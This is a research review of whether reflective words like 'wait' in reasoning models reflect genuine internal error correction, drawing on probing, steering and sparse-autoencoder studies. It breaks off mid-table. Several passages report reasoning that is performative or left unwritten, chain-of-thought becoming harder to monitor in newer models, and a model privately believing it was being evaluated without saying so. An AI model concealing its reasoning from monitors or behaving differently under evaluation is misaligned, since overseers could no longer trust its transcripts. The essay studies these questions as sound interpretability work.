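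Each of the eight models tested wrote four questions, and three of the eight checked the questions against explicit rules, including a ban on copying existing ones. Each model then saw which of its questions had failed, wrote about what had gone wrong and tried again. The average share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. But when a second attempt failed, it broke the same kind of rule as the first in 85.4% of cases, compared with the 74.7% expected if the failures were shuffled at random.

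The excess over chance is modest, and the comparison with a plain retry weakens the case for reflection more. When the model retried the failed questions without writing itself any advice, it did about as well as when it first wrote keywords or step-by-step instructions. Only writing an explanation of the error gave a small advantage. Much of the improvement evidently came from retrying.

In one of the transcripts, the written reflection did little to constrain what followed. OpenAI's o4-mini considered a well-known riddle about lily pads, wrongly stated that it wasn't part of the test, and submitted it. On the second attempt, the model gave the same justification and submitted the same riddle. Weatherhead and colleagues prompted all of this reflection after the judging models had flagged the failures, so the study concerns the usefulness of written self-criticism more than a model's spontaneous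 use of "wait".

### "Reasoning features" that respond to words

If reflective language is often just style, researchers who look inside a model for reflection may find only the style. Several teams have searched for "reasoning features" by running a sparse autoencoder on reasoning traces and ordinary prose, then choosing the features that are more active on the traces. But words like "wait", "but" and "let's" are also much more common in the traces, so a feature that only detects such words would pass this test.

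Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. They describe an activation on a reasoning trace as the sum of a cue, such as the word "wait", which always points in the same direction, and the rest of the reasoning, which takes a different form each time and is spread over many directions. An SAE has to balance accuracy against the total strength of the features it uses:

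$$\min_z \ \lVert h - Wz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

Here *W* contains the learned directions, *z* contains their strengths and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the directions are perpendicular and have unit length, the solution reduces every strength by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. If λ is 0.4 and the cue has a strength of 1, the SAE reduces the cue to 0.8. If the rest of the reasoning also has a total length of 1 but is spread evenly over 100 directions, its strength in each direction is only 0.1, because 100 × 0.1² = 1. These values are below 0.2, so the SAE sets them all to zero, even though the reasoning was as large as the cue in the activation.

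To test real SAEs, the researchers chose the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They found the words that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into short passages of ordinary web text. Usually they inserted three single tokens, or two or three words that often occur together. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active.

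Those percentages include small effects. In the seven model-and-layer combinations the paper covers in most detail, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large effect, meaning their average activation rose by at least 0.8 times the typical spread. Even the lower figure is a serious problem for anyone who has labelled a feature "reasoning" only by comparing texts.

For features that didn't respond to inserted words, Ma and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples. It wrote passages that contained no reasoning but still activated the feature, and paraphrased reasoning traces until the feature was no longer active. None of the 248 features examined this way met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

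This second stage is very demanding, since the language model had up to ten rounds to defeat each feature, and perhaps few features of any kind could survive that. Running the same search on features for an uncontroversial subject, such as cookery, would show whether reasoning features fail more often than others. The researchers limit their conclusion to single features and accept that reasoning could be spread over many features, or mixed with cues in one. A feature that responds to "wait" could also help cause the model to check its reasoning, since the model's own words become part of its input.

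### Whether "wait" still signals an error

The most direct test of the functional claim is whether a model writes "wait" more often after an error. If the word were only a matter of style, the error should make no difference. Kou and colleagues tested this in OLMo-3 by taking the correct opening steps of a solution and making a copy with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both versions and recorded whether a revision marker appeared within two sentences.

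The experiment has the same form as a hearing test, in which a person sometimes presses the button after a tone and sometimes presses it after silence. A "wait" after an error is a hit, and a "wait" after correct steps is a false alarm. Counting hits alone would be misleading, because a model that wrote "wait" after every line would score 100%. Signal detection theory therefore separates how well the model distinguishes the two cases from how readily it responds:

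$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\,].$$

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, higher rates become positive and lower rates negative. The sensitivity *d′* is zero if the model writes "wait" equally often with and without an error. The criterion *c* falls as the model writes "wait" more often, whether or not there is an error.

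| OLMo-3-7B | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *z* of hits | *z* of false alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | −0.073 | −0.845 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 0.634 | −0.662 | 1.29 | 0.01 |

For the base model, *d′* is −0.073 + 0.845 = 0.77, and *c* is half of 0.073 + 0.845, or 0.46. After training, the rounded rates give a *d′* of 0.634 + 0.662, or just under 1.30. The published figure is 1.29, which includes a small correction to the rates. The new *c* is half of 0.662 − 0.634, or 0.01. The trained model was more likely to write "wait" in general, but its use of the word also depended more on whether there was an error.

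This surprised the researchers, who had preregistered the opposite prediction. They had reasoned from the history of languages, in which common expressions often lose their original meaning. "Going to" once described movement and now often just marks the future. Reinforcement learning rewards every word in a successful solution, including a "wait" that followed a correct step, so they expected training to weaken the link between "wait" and errors in a similar way.

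Some uses of "wait" became emptier. In one solution, the late model used the word 36 times, including in the sentence "Wait, 2 is 2/1." The base model had used it 10 times on the same problem. But overall the word became a better signal. Revisions may also have become more common. Human experts who labelled 60 sentences, without knowing which model had written them, put the share that revised something at 1.3% for the base model and 15.9% late in training. The sample is tiny, and when two language models were used to judge the same sentences, the share fell according to one of them.

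The test can also explain why so many reflections seem pointless. Suppose that one step in ten contains an error. After training, the probability that a "wait" follows an error is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.737}{0.1 \times 0.737 + 0.9 \times 0.254} \approx 24\%.$$

About three-quarters of the uses would then follow a correct step, because correct steps are so much more common than errors. But the probability of an error would still be about 25% where the model wrote "wait", compared with only about 4% where it didn't. A large share of confirmatory reflections is therefore weak evidence that the model can't detect errors.

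The result isn't limited to this form of training. In two OLMo-3 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, *d′* for all revision markers together ended at 1.02 and 0.86. But the experiment covers only planted arithmetic errors. These may be easier for a model to detect than its own errors, because whatever caused an error may also keep the model from detecting it. That could be one reason R1 and QwQ so rarely corrected their final answers.

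So the historical claim is very probably true of most models, and the strongest functional claim is false of OLMo-3. These results are compatible because "wait" tends to follow mistakes in ordinary text, so a model can learn this style well only if something in its computation distinguishes mistaken steps from correct ones.

That ability could be quite shallow, and it doesn't necessarily lead to a correction. A model may also have it without writing "wait". After training, OLMo-3 didn't write the word within two sentences of 26.3% of the planted errors. It may have missed them, corrected them without comment or registered them internally without correcting them. The 17 runs in which models improved without the word are also ambiguous, because a count of "wait" can't detect checks that a model makes in other words or in none. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the model's activations,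 which can reveal changes in the answer it favours whether or not it writes about them (see the next section).

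## Whether reflective wording accompanies an internal change

Suppose again that a model has written 75 as the sum of 47 and 38. A researcher can stop it at any later point, measure which answer it favours and compare that with what it has written. There are four possible combinations.

| | The favoured answer changes | The favoured answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes "Wait" | It writes "Wait" and comes to favour 85 | It writes "Wait", repeats the sum and still favours 75 |
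| The model writes no such word | It comes to favour 85 without comment | It carries on with 75 |

People who regard reflection as a style expect the model's answer to stay the same after most uses of "Wait", while their opponents expect it to change. The answer can also change internally without any reflective wording, which matters to both sides because such a change can't be detected from a transcript.

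A model can check its answer and keep it, just as an accountant can add up a column twice and get the same total. Most of the studies below track the answer a model favours, so they can show that a reflection didn't change that answer, but not that the model checked nothing.

### Finding the answer before the model gives it

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The researchers cut off each written chain of reasoning at many points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways.

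- A probe read the model's activations up to the cut.
- Forced answering interrupted the model and made it choose A, B, C or D immediately.
- A monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text. It could reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet indicate an answer, which discouraged it from solving the question itself.

A linear probe on a single token did little better than guessing. The team therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token's activation and combines the weighted activations. Apparently, a probe can read the model's current answer at only some tokens.

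On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started close to chance and improved gradually. The researchers summarised the difference by comparing how steeply each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A value near zero in the table means the answer became clear from the text at about the same rate as the internal measure improved.

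| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS, whose gap on the hard questions was still about half as large as on the easy ones. Because the measure compares slopes, reasoning would count as genuine even if the probe stayed ahead of the monitor by the same amount throughout.

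When the team stopped R1's reasoning as soon as the probe was 95% confident, R1 kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, with an 80% threshold, it also kept 97% of its accuracy and used 50% fewer tokens. So even on hard questions, R1 wrote much of its text after the probe could usually decode a good answer.

### "Wait" without a change of answer

One easy question given to R1 was what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in answer B was above 90% before R1 had written a word. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

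To see whether reflective wording also occurs in such cases, Boppana and colleagues had the monitor label reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking in R1's answers to MMLU-Redux. They then separated out the 215 of 522 responses in which the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout.

| Kind of step | Rate per step, confident throughout | Rate per step, all other responses |
|---|---|---|
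| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 |

According to the paper's abstract, such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief, but the table doesn't support a claim that strong. Reflective steps were a little over twice as common in the less confident responses, but about one step in 50 was reflective even in responses where confidence stayed high throughout. The table also groups responses by confidence rather than by shifts in belief, so a response that stayed at 85% throughout would count among the less confident ones.

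Still, reflective wording was not about equally common in both groups, as it should be if it were purely a habit of style. R1 may write "wait" when its answer is changing, or harder questions may independently produce lower confidence and more reflective wording. Only the first explanation requires the word and the change to occur close together.

### Whether the word and the change coincide

Reflective wording and internal change coincide in some transcripts. When Boppana and colleagues asked R1 what a line of code prints in Python 3, the probe at first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 began to discuss the differences between the two versions. The text and the probe's prediction then switched to another answer together.

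The team looked for the same pattern across all the responses. They defined a shift as a 20% change in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next, and tested whether reflective steps were more common in the ten-step window after a shift. For R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as elsewhere on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, reflective steps tended to come before shifts, which would fit the idea that writing the words helps cause the change. But the results varied substantially with the window size and the threshold for a shift, and the researchers found no consistent relationship between reflective steps and nearby shifts.

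The link between reflective wording and internal change is therefore well supported for whole responses but doubtful for individual uses of "wait". The planted-error test on OLMo-3 in the previous section partly addresses this doubt. It showed that the model's use of the word depends on whether an error has just occurred, but it didn't measure what happened to the model's answer.

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, came at the question from the other side, by finding the largest change in each response and asking where the "waits" fell around it. They interrupted the model at successive points and calculated the probability it gave to the right answer. This usually rose in one sudden jump, which they located by comparing the average over four steps with the average over the four before:

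$$\text{jump} = \max_t \left[\frac{p_{t+1}+\dots+p_{t+4}}{4} - \frac{p_{t-4}+\dots+p_{t-1}}{4}\right].$$

If the probabilities are 4, 6, 10 and 12% before some point and 90, 94, 96 and 96% after it, the averages are 8% and 94%, and the jump is 86 percentage points.

Hwang and colleagues call a "wait" before the jump a *rethink* and a "wait" after it a *recall*. After a rethink, the model typically raises an objection or another possibility ("Wait, but actually…"). With a recall, it typically announces a double-check of an answer it has already reached. Because these uses are quite different, a count that combines them gives little information about either.

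The names suggest a causal link that the method can't establish, because it sorts the words only by position. A "wait" that comes before the jump may be unrelated to it. To get better evidence of an effect, the researchers compared two models built on Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek had fine-tuned R1-32B on about 800,000 examples, while s1.1-32B learned from only about 1,000 reasoning traces. The smaller set was enough to teach the wording, since s1.1 wrote "wait" before the jump about 1.5 times as often as R1-32B. But a rethink in R1-32B was about four times as likely as one in s1.1 to lead to a rise of more than 80 percentage points within the next 384 tokens.

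This is some of the best evidence that the wording and the internal change are separable. A model can learn the phrase from a thousand examples and use it in roughly the right places, while the change that should follow it mostly doesn't occur.

Hwang and colleagues also prevented the models from writing certain words. In R1-32B, "wait", "alternatively", "but", "in" and "if" were more common in wrong answers than in right ones, but blocking them lowered the model's average score on three benchmarks from 81.0% to 77.3%. Blocking words associated with right answers, such as "therefore", lowered it only to 80.2%. Words that are more common in wrong answers can evidently still help. In s1.1, blocking the words associated with wrong answers made almost no difference (70.2% before, 71.2% after). These results don't show the effect of "wait" in particular, because the researchers blocked it together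 with the other words.

### Isolated repairs and late bursts

If most rethinking happens before the model finds its answer, reflection that continues late into a response may be a sign of trouble. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) examined this in 6,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The same model, with its long reasoning turned off, scored each line from 0 to 100 for how strongly the line retracted or redid earlier work. They counted retractions within 500 words of each other as one burst.

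In the 2024 problems, with the cut-off between 20 and 40, at least 93% of correct solutions contained a retraction, so finding one was little evidence that a solution was wrong. The first retraction usually came earlier in correct solutions, after a median of about 2,000 words compared with 3,000 in wrong ones. The clearest difference was in the last twentieth of the text, where retractions made up 4–5% of lines in correct solutions and 21–25% in wrong ones. Wrong solutions also averaged nearly five bursts of two or more retractions, compared with fewer than two in correct solutions.

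The pattern held in 11 other combinations of models and datasets. It is useful for deciding when to stop a model, but it doesn't show that the late reflections were idle. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen concluded that an equation had no solution, then objected that this contradicted Hensel's lemma and wrote, "Wait, wait, maybe my error is in the initial steps." The objection was correct, because the lemma guarantees a solution there. Yet the passage counts as a burst, and Qwen's final answer was 134 instead of the correct 110.

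A late burst may therefore mean that the model keeps detecting a real problem but can't fix it. All of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's labels come from the text, so they can't distinguish a model whose favoured answer keeps changing from one that merely keeps writing "wait". Running an attention probe on the same solutions would show which is happening.

### Whether the model represents that it is wrong

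A probe that predicts a model's final answer predicts wrong answers as readily as right ones. To correct itself for a reason rather than by chance, a model also needs an internal state that differs when its answer is wrong.

Boppana and colleagues cite work from 2025 that looks for such a state. One of these papers, *Knowing before saying*, by Afzal and colleagues, reports that before a chain of reasoning is complete, a model's representations already encode information about whether it will succeed. Boppana and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The attention probe's confidence closely followed the accuracy of the model's forced answers, which is why stopping at high confidence reduced accuracy so little.

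However, a probe could predict correctness just because the activations represent the question's difficulty, even if the model has not assessed its own answer. It would be more convincing if the probe could separate correct from incorrect attempts at the same question.

A similar ambiguity affects moral self-correction, in which a user asks a model to make its answer less toxic or biased without saying what is wrong. The outputs improve, but researchers disagree about whether anything changes inside the model beyond what is needed to produce different words. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained a toxicity classifier on a separate set of comments and used its weights as a direction. They then gave Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight assistant, this kind of instruction for ten rounds and measured how closely its activations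 matched that direction, averaged over all layers.

With moral instructions, the activations became less toxic by this measure and stabilised after several rounds, as did the text. With immoral instructions, the activations became more toxic than with no instruction. When the team inserted an immoral instruction at rounds 2, 5 and 8 of an otherwise moral conversation, measured toxicity rose immediately, regardless of the earlier rounds.

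So the hidden states change along with the outputs. But the model was reading a conversation that contained the instructions and its own earlier answers, and a toxicity direction should respond to toxic text from any source. We would expect the immediate rise after an immoral instruction if the direction mainly responded to the latest message. Adding or removing the direction while keeping the instruction fixed would test whether the change in activations causes the change in wording.

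### Changes of answer without any words

The clearest examples of silent backtracking come from a model that doesn't write its reasoning. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn-0125, which has 3.5 billion parameters and passes its activations through the same four layers again and again before it produces a token:

$$h_i = R(h_{i-1}), \qquad p_i = \text{softmax}(C(h_i)).$$

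Here *R* is the repeated block, *C* the final layers, and $p_i$ the next-token probabilities after *i* repetitions. Huginn's developers trained it with varying numbers of repetitions, so its final layers can accept the activations after any repetition. No probe is needed, because $p_i$ is what the model would output if it stopped after *i* repetitions.

Cui and Ye gave Huginn 260 multiple-choice questions, each in 25 different orders, and tracked the probabilities of the four options over 30 repetitions. When asked what starfish are, Huginn first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". They counted a case as backtracking if one option led for at least three repetitions in a row, another later did the same, and the second became the final answer.

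Huginn backtracked in 32% of cases, and its accuracy in those cases was 34% higher than in the rest. The paper doesn't specify whether that is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points, but its other figures suggest a relative one. The option Huginn changed to was correct in 52% of backtracks. A relative increase would put accuracy without backtracking at about 39%, while a 34-point difference would put it at about 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

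| Option that Huginn abandoned | Share of backtracks |
|---|---|
| Wrong option most similar in meaning to the question | 72% |
| Second most similar | 22% |
| Least similar | 6% |

Cui and Ye compare the 72% with a chance level of 25%, for four options. The three wrong options account for all the cases in the table, so 33% is probably the fairer comparison, but 72% is far above both. Huginn tends to start with the most superficially plausible wrong answer and then switch away from it, which looks like error correction rather than random wavering. But the correction is unreliable, since nearly half of the backtracks ended at a wrong answer.

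The changes also depended on the question. When the wrong options were plausible, the probabilities took 54% more repetitions to settle than when the wrong options were obviously unrelated. When the researchers replaced the right option with another wrong one, the probabilities stayed spread out to the end.

Cui and Ye conclude that Huginn is more accurate because it revises its answers, but their comparison can't establish this, since cases with and without backtracking may involve different questions. A direct test would be to stop Huginn before it backtracks and score the answer it favours at that point. Huginn's behaviour shows that a network can abandon an answer without words, but Huginn is a small model with an unusual design, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary models do this.

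There is evidence that an ordinary model can have beliefs it doesn't express in its output, but not that it can change its mind without expressing it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. An accurate reconstruction means that the description preserved much of the information in the activation. The team used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which Claude believed that it was being evaluated but didn't mention it in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the team also checked these cases with independent methods.

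### Unspoken reasoning in newer models

Anthropic's interpretability team now treats it as a practical problem that more of a model's thinking may take place without appearing in the text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published in December, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The Mythos result measures what the model can do without writing out its reasoning, not how much reasoning it leaves out in normal use.

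The results in *Reasoning Theater* suggest that the problem should grow as models improve. Boppana and colleagues repeated their MMLU-Redux test on smaller models trained to imitate R1. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. In the full R1, with 671 billion, it was accurate almost immediately. The text lagged furthest behind the activations on easy questions, and more questions are easy for a more capable model.

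Whether reflective wording accompanies an internal change affects how much a transcript can reveal about a disposition to self-correct. A new model that writes "wait" half as often as its predecessor may just make fewer errors. To check, a researcher could repeat the planted-error test and also measure which answer the model favours. If the model returns to favouring the correct answer without writing any reflection, it can still self-correct and has lost only the wording.

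## What triggers self-correction inside a model

To correct a sum from 75 to 85, a model must be able to detect that 75 is wrong, and something must trigger it to recheck the sum. If either condition fails, the wrong sum stays in the transcript, so the transcript alone doesn't show which one failed. Researchers have tried to separate the two by changing the text that a model continues or the activations it computes while doing so.

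### Reflection in base models

Base models already have some ability to recognise and correct their own errors. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* tested 40 saved copies of OLMo-2 on six sets of problems that the copies had answered wrongly. In 154 of the 240 combinations of copy and problem set, the copy corrected at least one of its own errors after the word "Wait,". One correction is a weak criterion, since most of the sets contained more than a hundred problems. On one programming task, the models began to point out their own errors earlier in training than they began to fix them, so the two abilities seem to develop separately.

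The same team compared "Wait," with no prompt at all and with the sentence "Wait, I made a mistake", this time using planted errors. The results fitted a simple mixture:

$$\text{accuracy with "Wait,"} = e A + (1-e)B.$$

Here *e* is how often the model explicitly recognises an error after "Wait,", *A* is its accuracy when the text includes an admission of a mistake, and *B* is its accuracy with no prompt and no comment. With invented values of 40%, 70% and 10%, the formula gives 34%. On this account, "Wait," helps only when the model goes on to recognise a mistake. The paper presents this as establishing a causal link, but a model may also recognise errors more often on problems it finds easier.

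*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the internal state that precedes a reflection. It compares Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, with a reasoning model of the same size from DeepSeek. On MATH-500, the base model reflected in 0.6% of its answers and the reasoning model in nearly all of them. When the base model continued the reasoning model's text from a point where that model had written "wait", it reflected in 18.6% of cases.

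They conclude that the base model has a latent capacity for reflection. The result does show that the base model can write "wait", but text in the style of a reasoning model could make that word likely whether or not there is anything to reconsider. Cutting the same text at points where the reasoning model had *not* written "wait" would show how much of the 18.6% comes from style.

#### The reflection vector

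To find a direction for reflection, Zhu and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token before each "wait". That token was often a full stop, a closing bracket or a word such as "But". They also recorded activations at tokens of the same form that were not followed by reflection within 100 tokens. The reflection vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations.

Activations at full stops differ from those at ordinary words, so without the matching, the vector might mostly distinguish punctuation from everything else. The matching doesn't remove other differences, such as whether a full stop follows a finished answer or falls in the middle of a calculation. That difference could still affect the vector, because reasoning models often write "wait" just after finishing an answer.

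A more serious weakness is that the team identified reflection by searching for keywords, and "wait" accounted for about 97.2% of the matches. The vector therefore separates states that lead to the word "wait" from states that don't, whether or not the model then reconsiders anything. Zhu and colleagues reply that the vector is very different from the model's embedding of "wait", the list of numbers that represents the word at the input. But a state in a middle layer can make a later layer produce a word without resembling that word's embedding. The problem is common in this research. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that "wait" made up 87% of the matches for its list of reversal phrases, and calls this count "a surface measure".

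For steering, Zhu and colleagues used an unusual formula:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v.$$

Ordinary steering adds the same amount of *v* everywhere, whereas this version scales the component along *v* that the activation already has. A positive α therefore strengthens reflection only where the projection onto *v* is already positive, and pushes the activation further from reflection where the projection is negative.

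With this method, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 44.8% to 56.8%, and its answers roughly doubled in length. Extra length alone doesn't explain the gain, because making the model continue after an appended "wait" produced even longer answers but only 46.0% accuracy. A vector from science questions also worked on mathematics. But Zhu and colleagues don't report how often the steered models reflected, and they don't compare the vector with a random one. So the experiment is better evidence that the vector helps a base model with mathematics than that it makes the model reflect.

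### A direction that only the reasoning model uses

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) took activations from earlier in the text. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model that DeepSeek fine-tuned from it.

1. The reasoning model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked.
2. Both models read the same answers, and the team recorded their activations at layer 10 of 32.
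3. For each model, the team averaged the activations from 13 to 8 tokens before a backtrack and subtracted the average over the whole dataset.
4. They added each of the two resulting vectors to each model as it wrote.

The window 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack usually falls at the start of the preceding sentence. Activations from this window are less likely to encode the upcoming "Wait", and vectors taken from it steered the model better than vectors taken from the backtrack itself.

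The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, while unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity near zero. Either vector made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" more often, but neither had this effect on the base model. The base model evidently computes something very similar when it reads the same text, but nothing in its later layers turns that state into backtracking. Fine-tuning seems to have added that step. In Lewis's terms, the base model has only part of the causal basis for backtracking.

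Zhu and colleagues steered base models successfully, which may still be compatible with this result because the two teams measured different things. A base model could solve more problems under steering without writing "wait" more often.

Ward and colleagues also tested whether their vector simply made "wait" more probable. They used a method called the logit lens, which multiplies the vector by the matrix that converts a final activation into a score for each word. The layer-10 vector from the base model didn't noticeably raise the scores for "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers raised those scores but were worse at inducing backtracking. So the layer-10 vector must act through what the later layers compute from it.

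The direction is a poor probe, however. The projection was high across much of an ordinary answer, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was absent and often didn't when it was present. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals the model combines. Walsh and Barkett found the reverse in Gemma, where a property was easy to read but steering along it had no effect on the bets.

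Two details complicate the steering result. First, adding random noise to the activations also raised the rate of "wait", though by much less than the vector did. Perhaps the model reacts to a disturbance in its own processing, which could explain some of the vector's effect. Second, the steering results count keywords, which don't always mark real backtracking. GPT-4o judged that 63% of the sentences containing the keyword were backtracking without steering, but only 48% at high steering strengths, so some of the added "waits" probably didn't mark backtracking. GPT-4o may have been too strict, since the researchers judged that about 83% of the sentences their keywords picked out were real backtracking. The effect on backtracking is probably real but smaller than the word counts suggest, and the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

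### Uncertainty as a trigger

If the backtracking direction is one of several signals, uncertainty is an obvious candidate for another. In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) extracted reflection directions from three reasoning models: QwQ-32B and two that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from Llama and Qwen. They again found reflections by keyword, but took activations at the first token of each paragraph, where the model starts a new step, and steered only at those tokens.

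Steering worked both ways in all three models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, strengthening the direction in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model nearly tripled the length of its reasoning but did not improve its accuracy. Weakening it shortened the reasoning by 43.2% and lowered accuracy by 0.08 percentage points. Reflective text shrank two to three times as much as other text, so weakening the direction did more than make the models brief.

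The paper argues that uncertainty triggers reflection and offers two pieces of evidence. The first comes from a classifier trained to predict whether the answer was right. Its inputs were projections of the activation at the end of the reasoning onto the reflection directions at every layer. Its score was the chance that it ranked a right answer above a wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Classifier on the reflection directions | Classifier on the final layer's activation |
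|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Llama-8B | 0.772 | 0.736 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen-14B | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.564 | 0.555 |

The result for Qwen-14B is good, but the one for QwQ is barely better than guessing. The comparison also favours the reflection directions, because they use every layer while the alternative uses only the last. Random directions at every layer would have been a fairer baseline. By the end of its reasoning, a model has already reflected, so the classifier can't show what triggered the reflection.

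The second piece of evidence comes from the steps just before a reflection, where a trigger would have to occur. Yan and colleagues measured entropy, which is higher the more evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In DeepSeek's Llama-8B, average entropy was 0.734 in steps just before a reflection and 0.599 in steps not followed by one, a modest difference (*d* = 0.38). The comparison pools steps from all 1,319 questions, and hard questions could raise both entropy and the rate of reflection without one causing the other. Entropy can also be high because a model could phrase the next step in several ways, even if it would almost always reach the same answer. I think uncertainty is a plausible trigger, but testing this would require an experiment that changes it directly.

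Yan and colleagues found that reflection helped the Llama model most on MATH-500 problems of intermediate difficulty. Suppressing reflection lowered accuracy by 6.8 percentage points on these 41 problems, compared with 3.2 on problems the model usually solved and 0.2 on those it usually failed.

### The same error in two places

Reflection vectors come from places where a model did reconsider, so they explain little about why models so often fail to. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, studied this by giving a model the same error in two places. In one item, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the answer given is 3. The model ended its turn without adding anything when Tsui put that answer at the beginning of its own reply, but it objected that the answer is 2 when the same words came at the end of the user's message.

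The model plainly knew the right answer in both cases. Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

A value of 0 means the position of the error makes no difference, and 1 means the model never corrects the error in its own reply. Tsui used 286 trivial questions like the one above, 1,313 grade-school maths solutions with an inserted mistake, and 448 harder solutions with mistakes made by language models. On the grade-school problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 1.9% of the time when the error was in its own reply and 65.2% of the time when it was in the user's message. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652 = 97.1%.

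The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. A negative blind spot means the model corrected its own text more often than the user's.

The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even when it accounts for few failures. On the harder problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 2.0% of errors in its own reply and 18.1% in the user's message, a blind spot of 89%. But moving the error to the user's message would have prevented only about 16 of the 98 failures in every 100 attempts.

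The design also has a problem, which Tsui acknowledges. Moving the error to the user's message changes both who seems to have made it and whose turn it is. The model has to reply to a user's message, but after "The answer is 3" in its own reply, stopping is quite natural and leaves it no chance to correct the error.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) gives some evidence that authorship matters as well. Models flagged an error in a claim more often when the claim was presented as somebody else's than when they were told to distrust themselves. Presenting the claim this way also worked better than repeating it within the model's own reasoning, so a second look can't account for the whole effect. The experiments used only 30 trials per setting, and a probe on the final layer failed to predict which trials would end in a correction. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive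 Generation* (2026) gives a more mathematical explanation, based on how errors propagate through attention. Any such explanation must also explain why the same error does less harm in a user's message.

#### The role direction

Since the two versions of each problem contain the same words, Tsui could compare activations at the same token, the last one of the error:

$$d = \text{mean}(h_{\text{error in model's reply}} - h_{\text{error in user's message}}).$$

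Tsui calls *d* the conversational-role direction. Subtracting it should make the model process its own error more like a user's. Tsui subtracted it at one token in the 13th layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. As controls, he separately added *d* and a random vector of the same length. The table gives the share of correct answers at a steering strength of 3. He always derived *d* from the grade-school problems.

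| Model and errors | Own reply, no steering | Role direction subtracted | Opposite direction | Random direction | User's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
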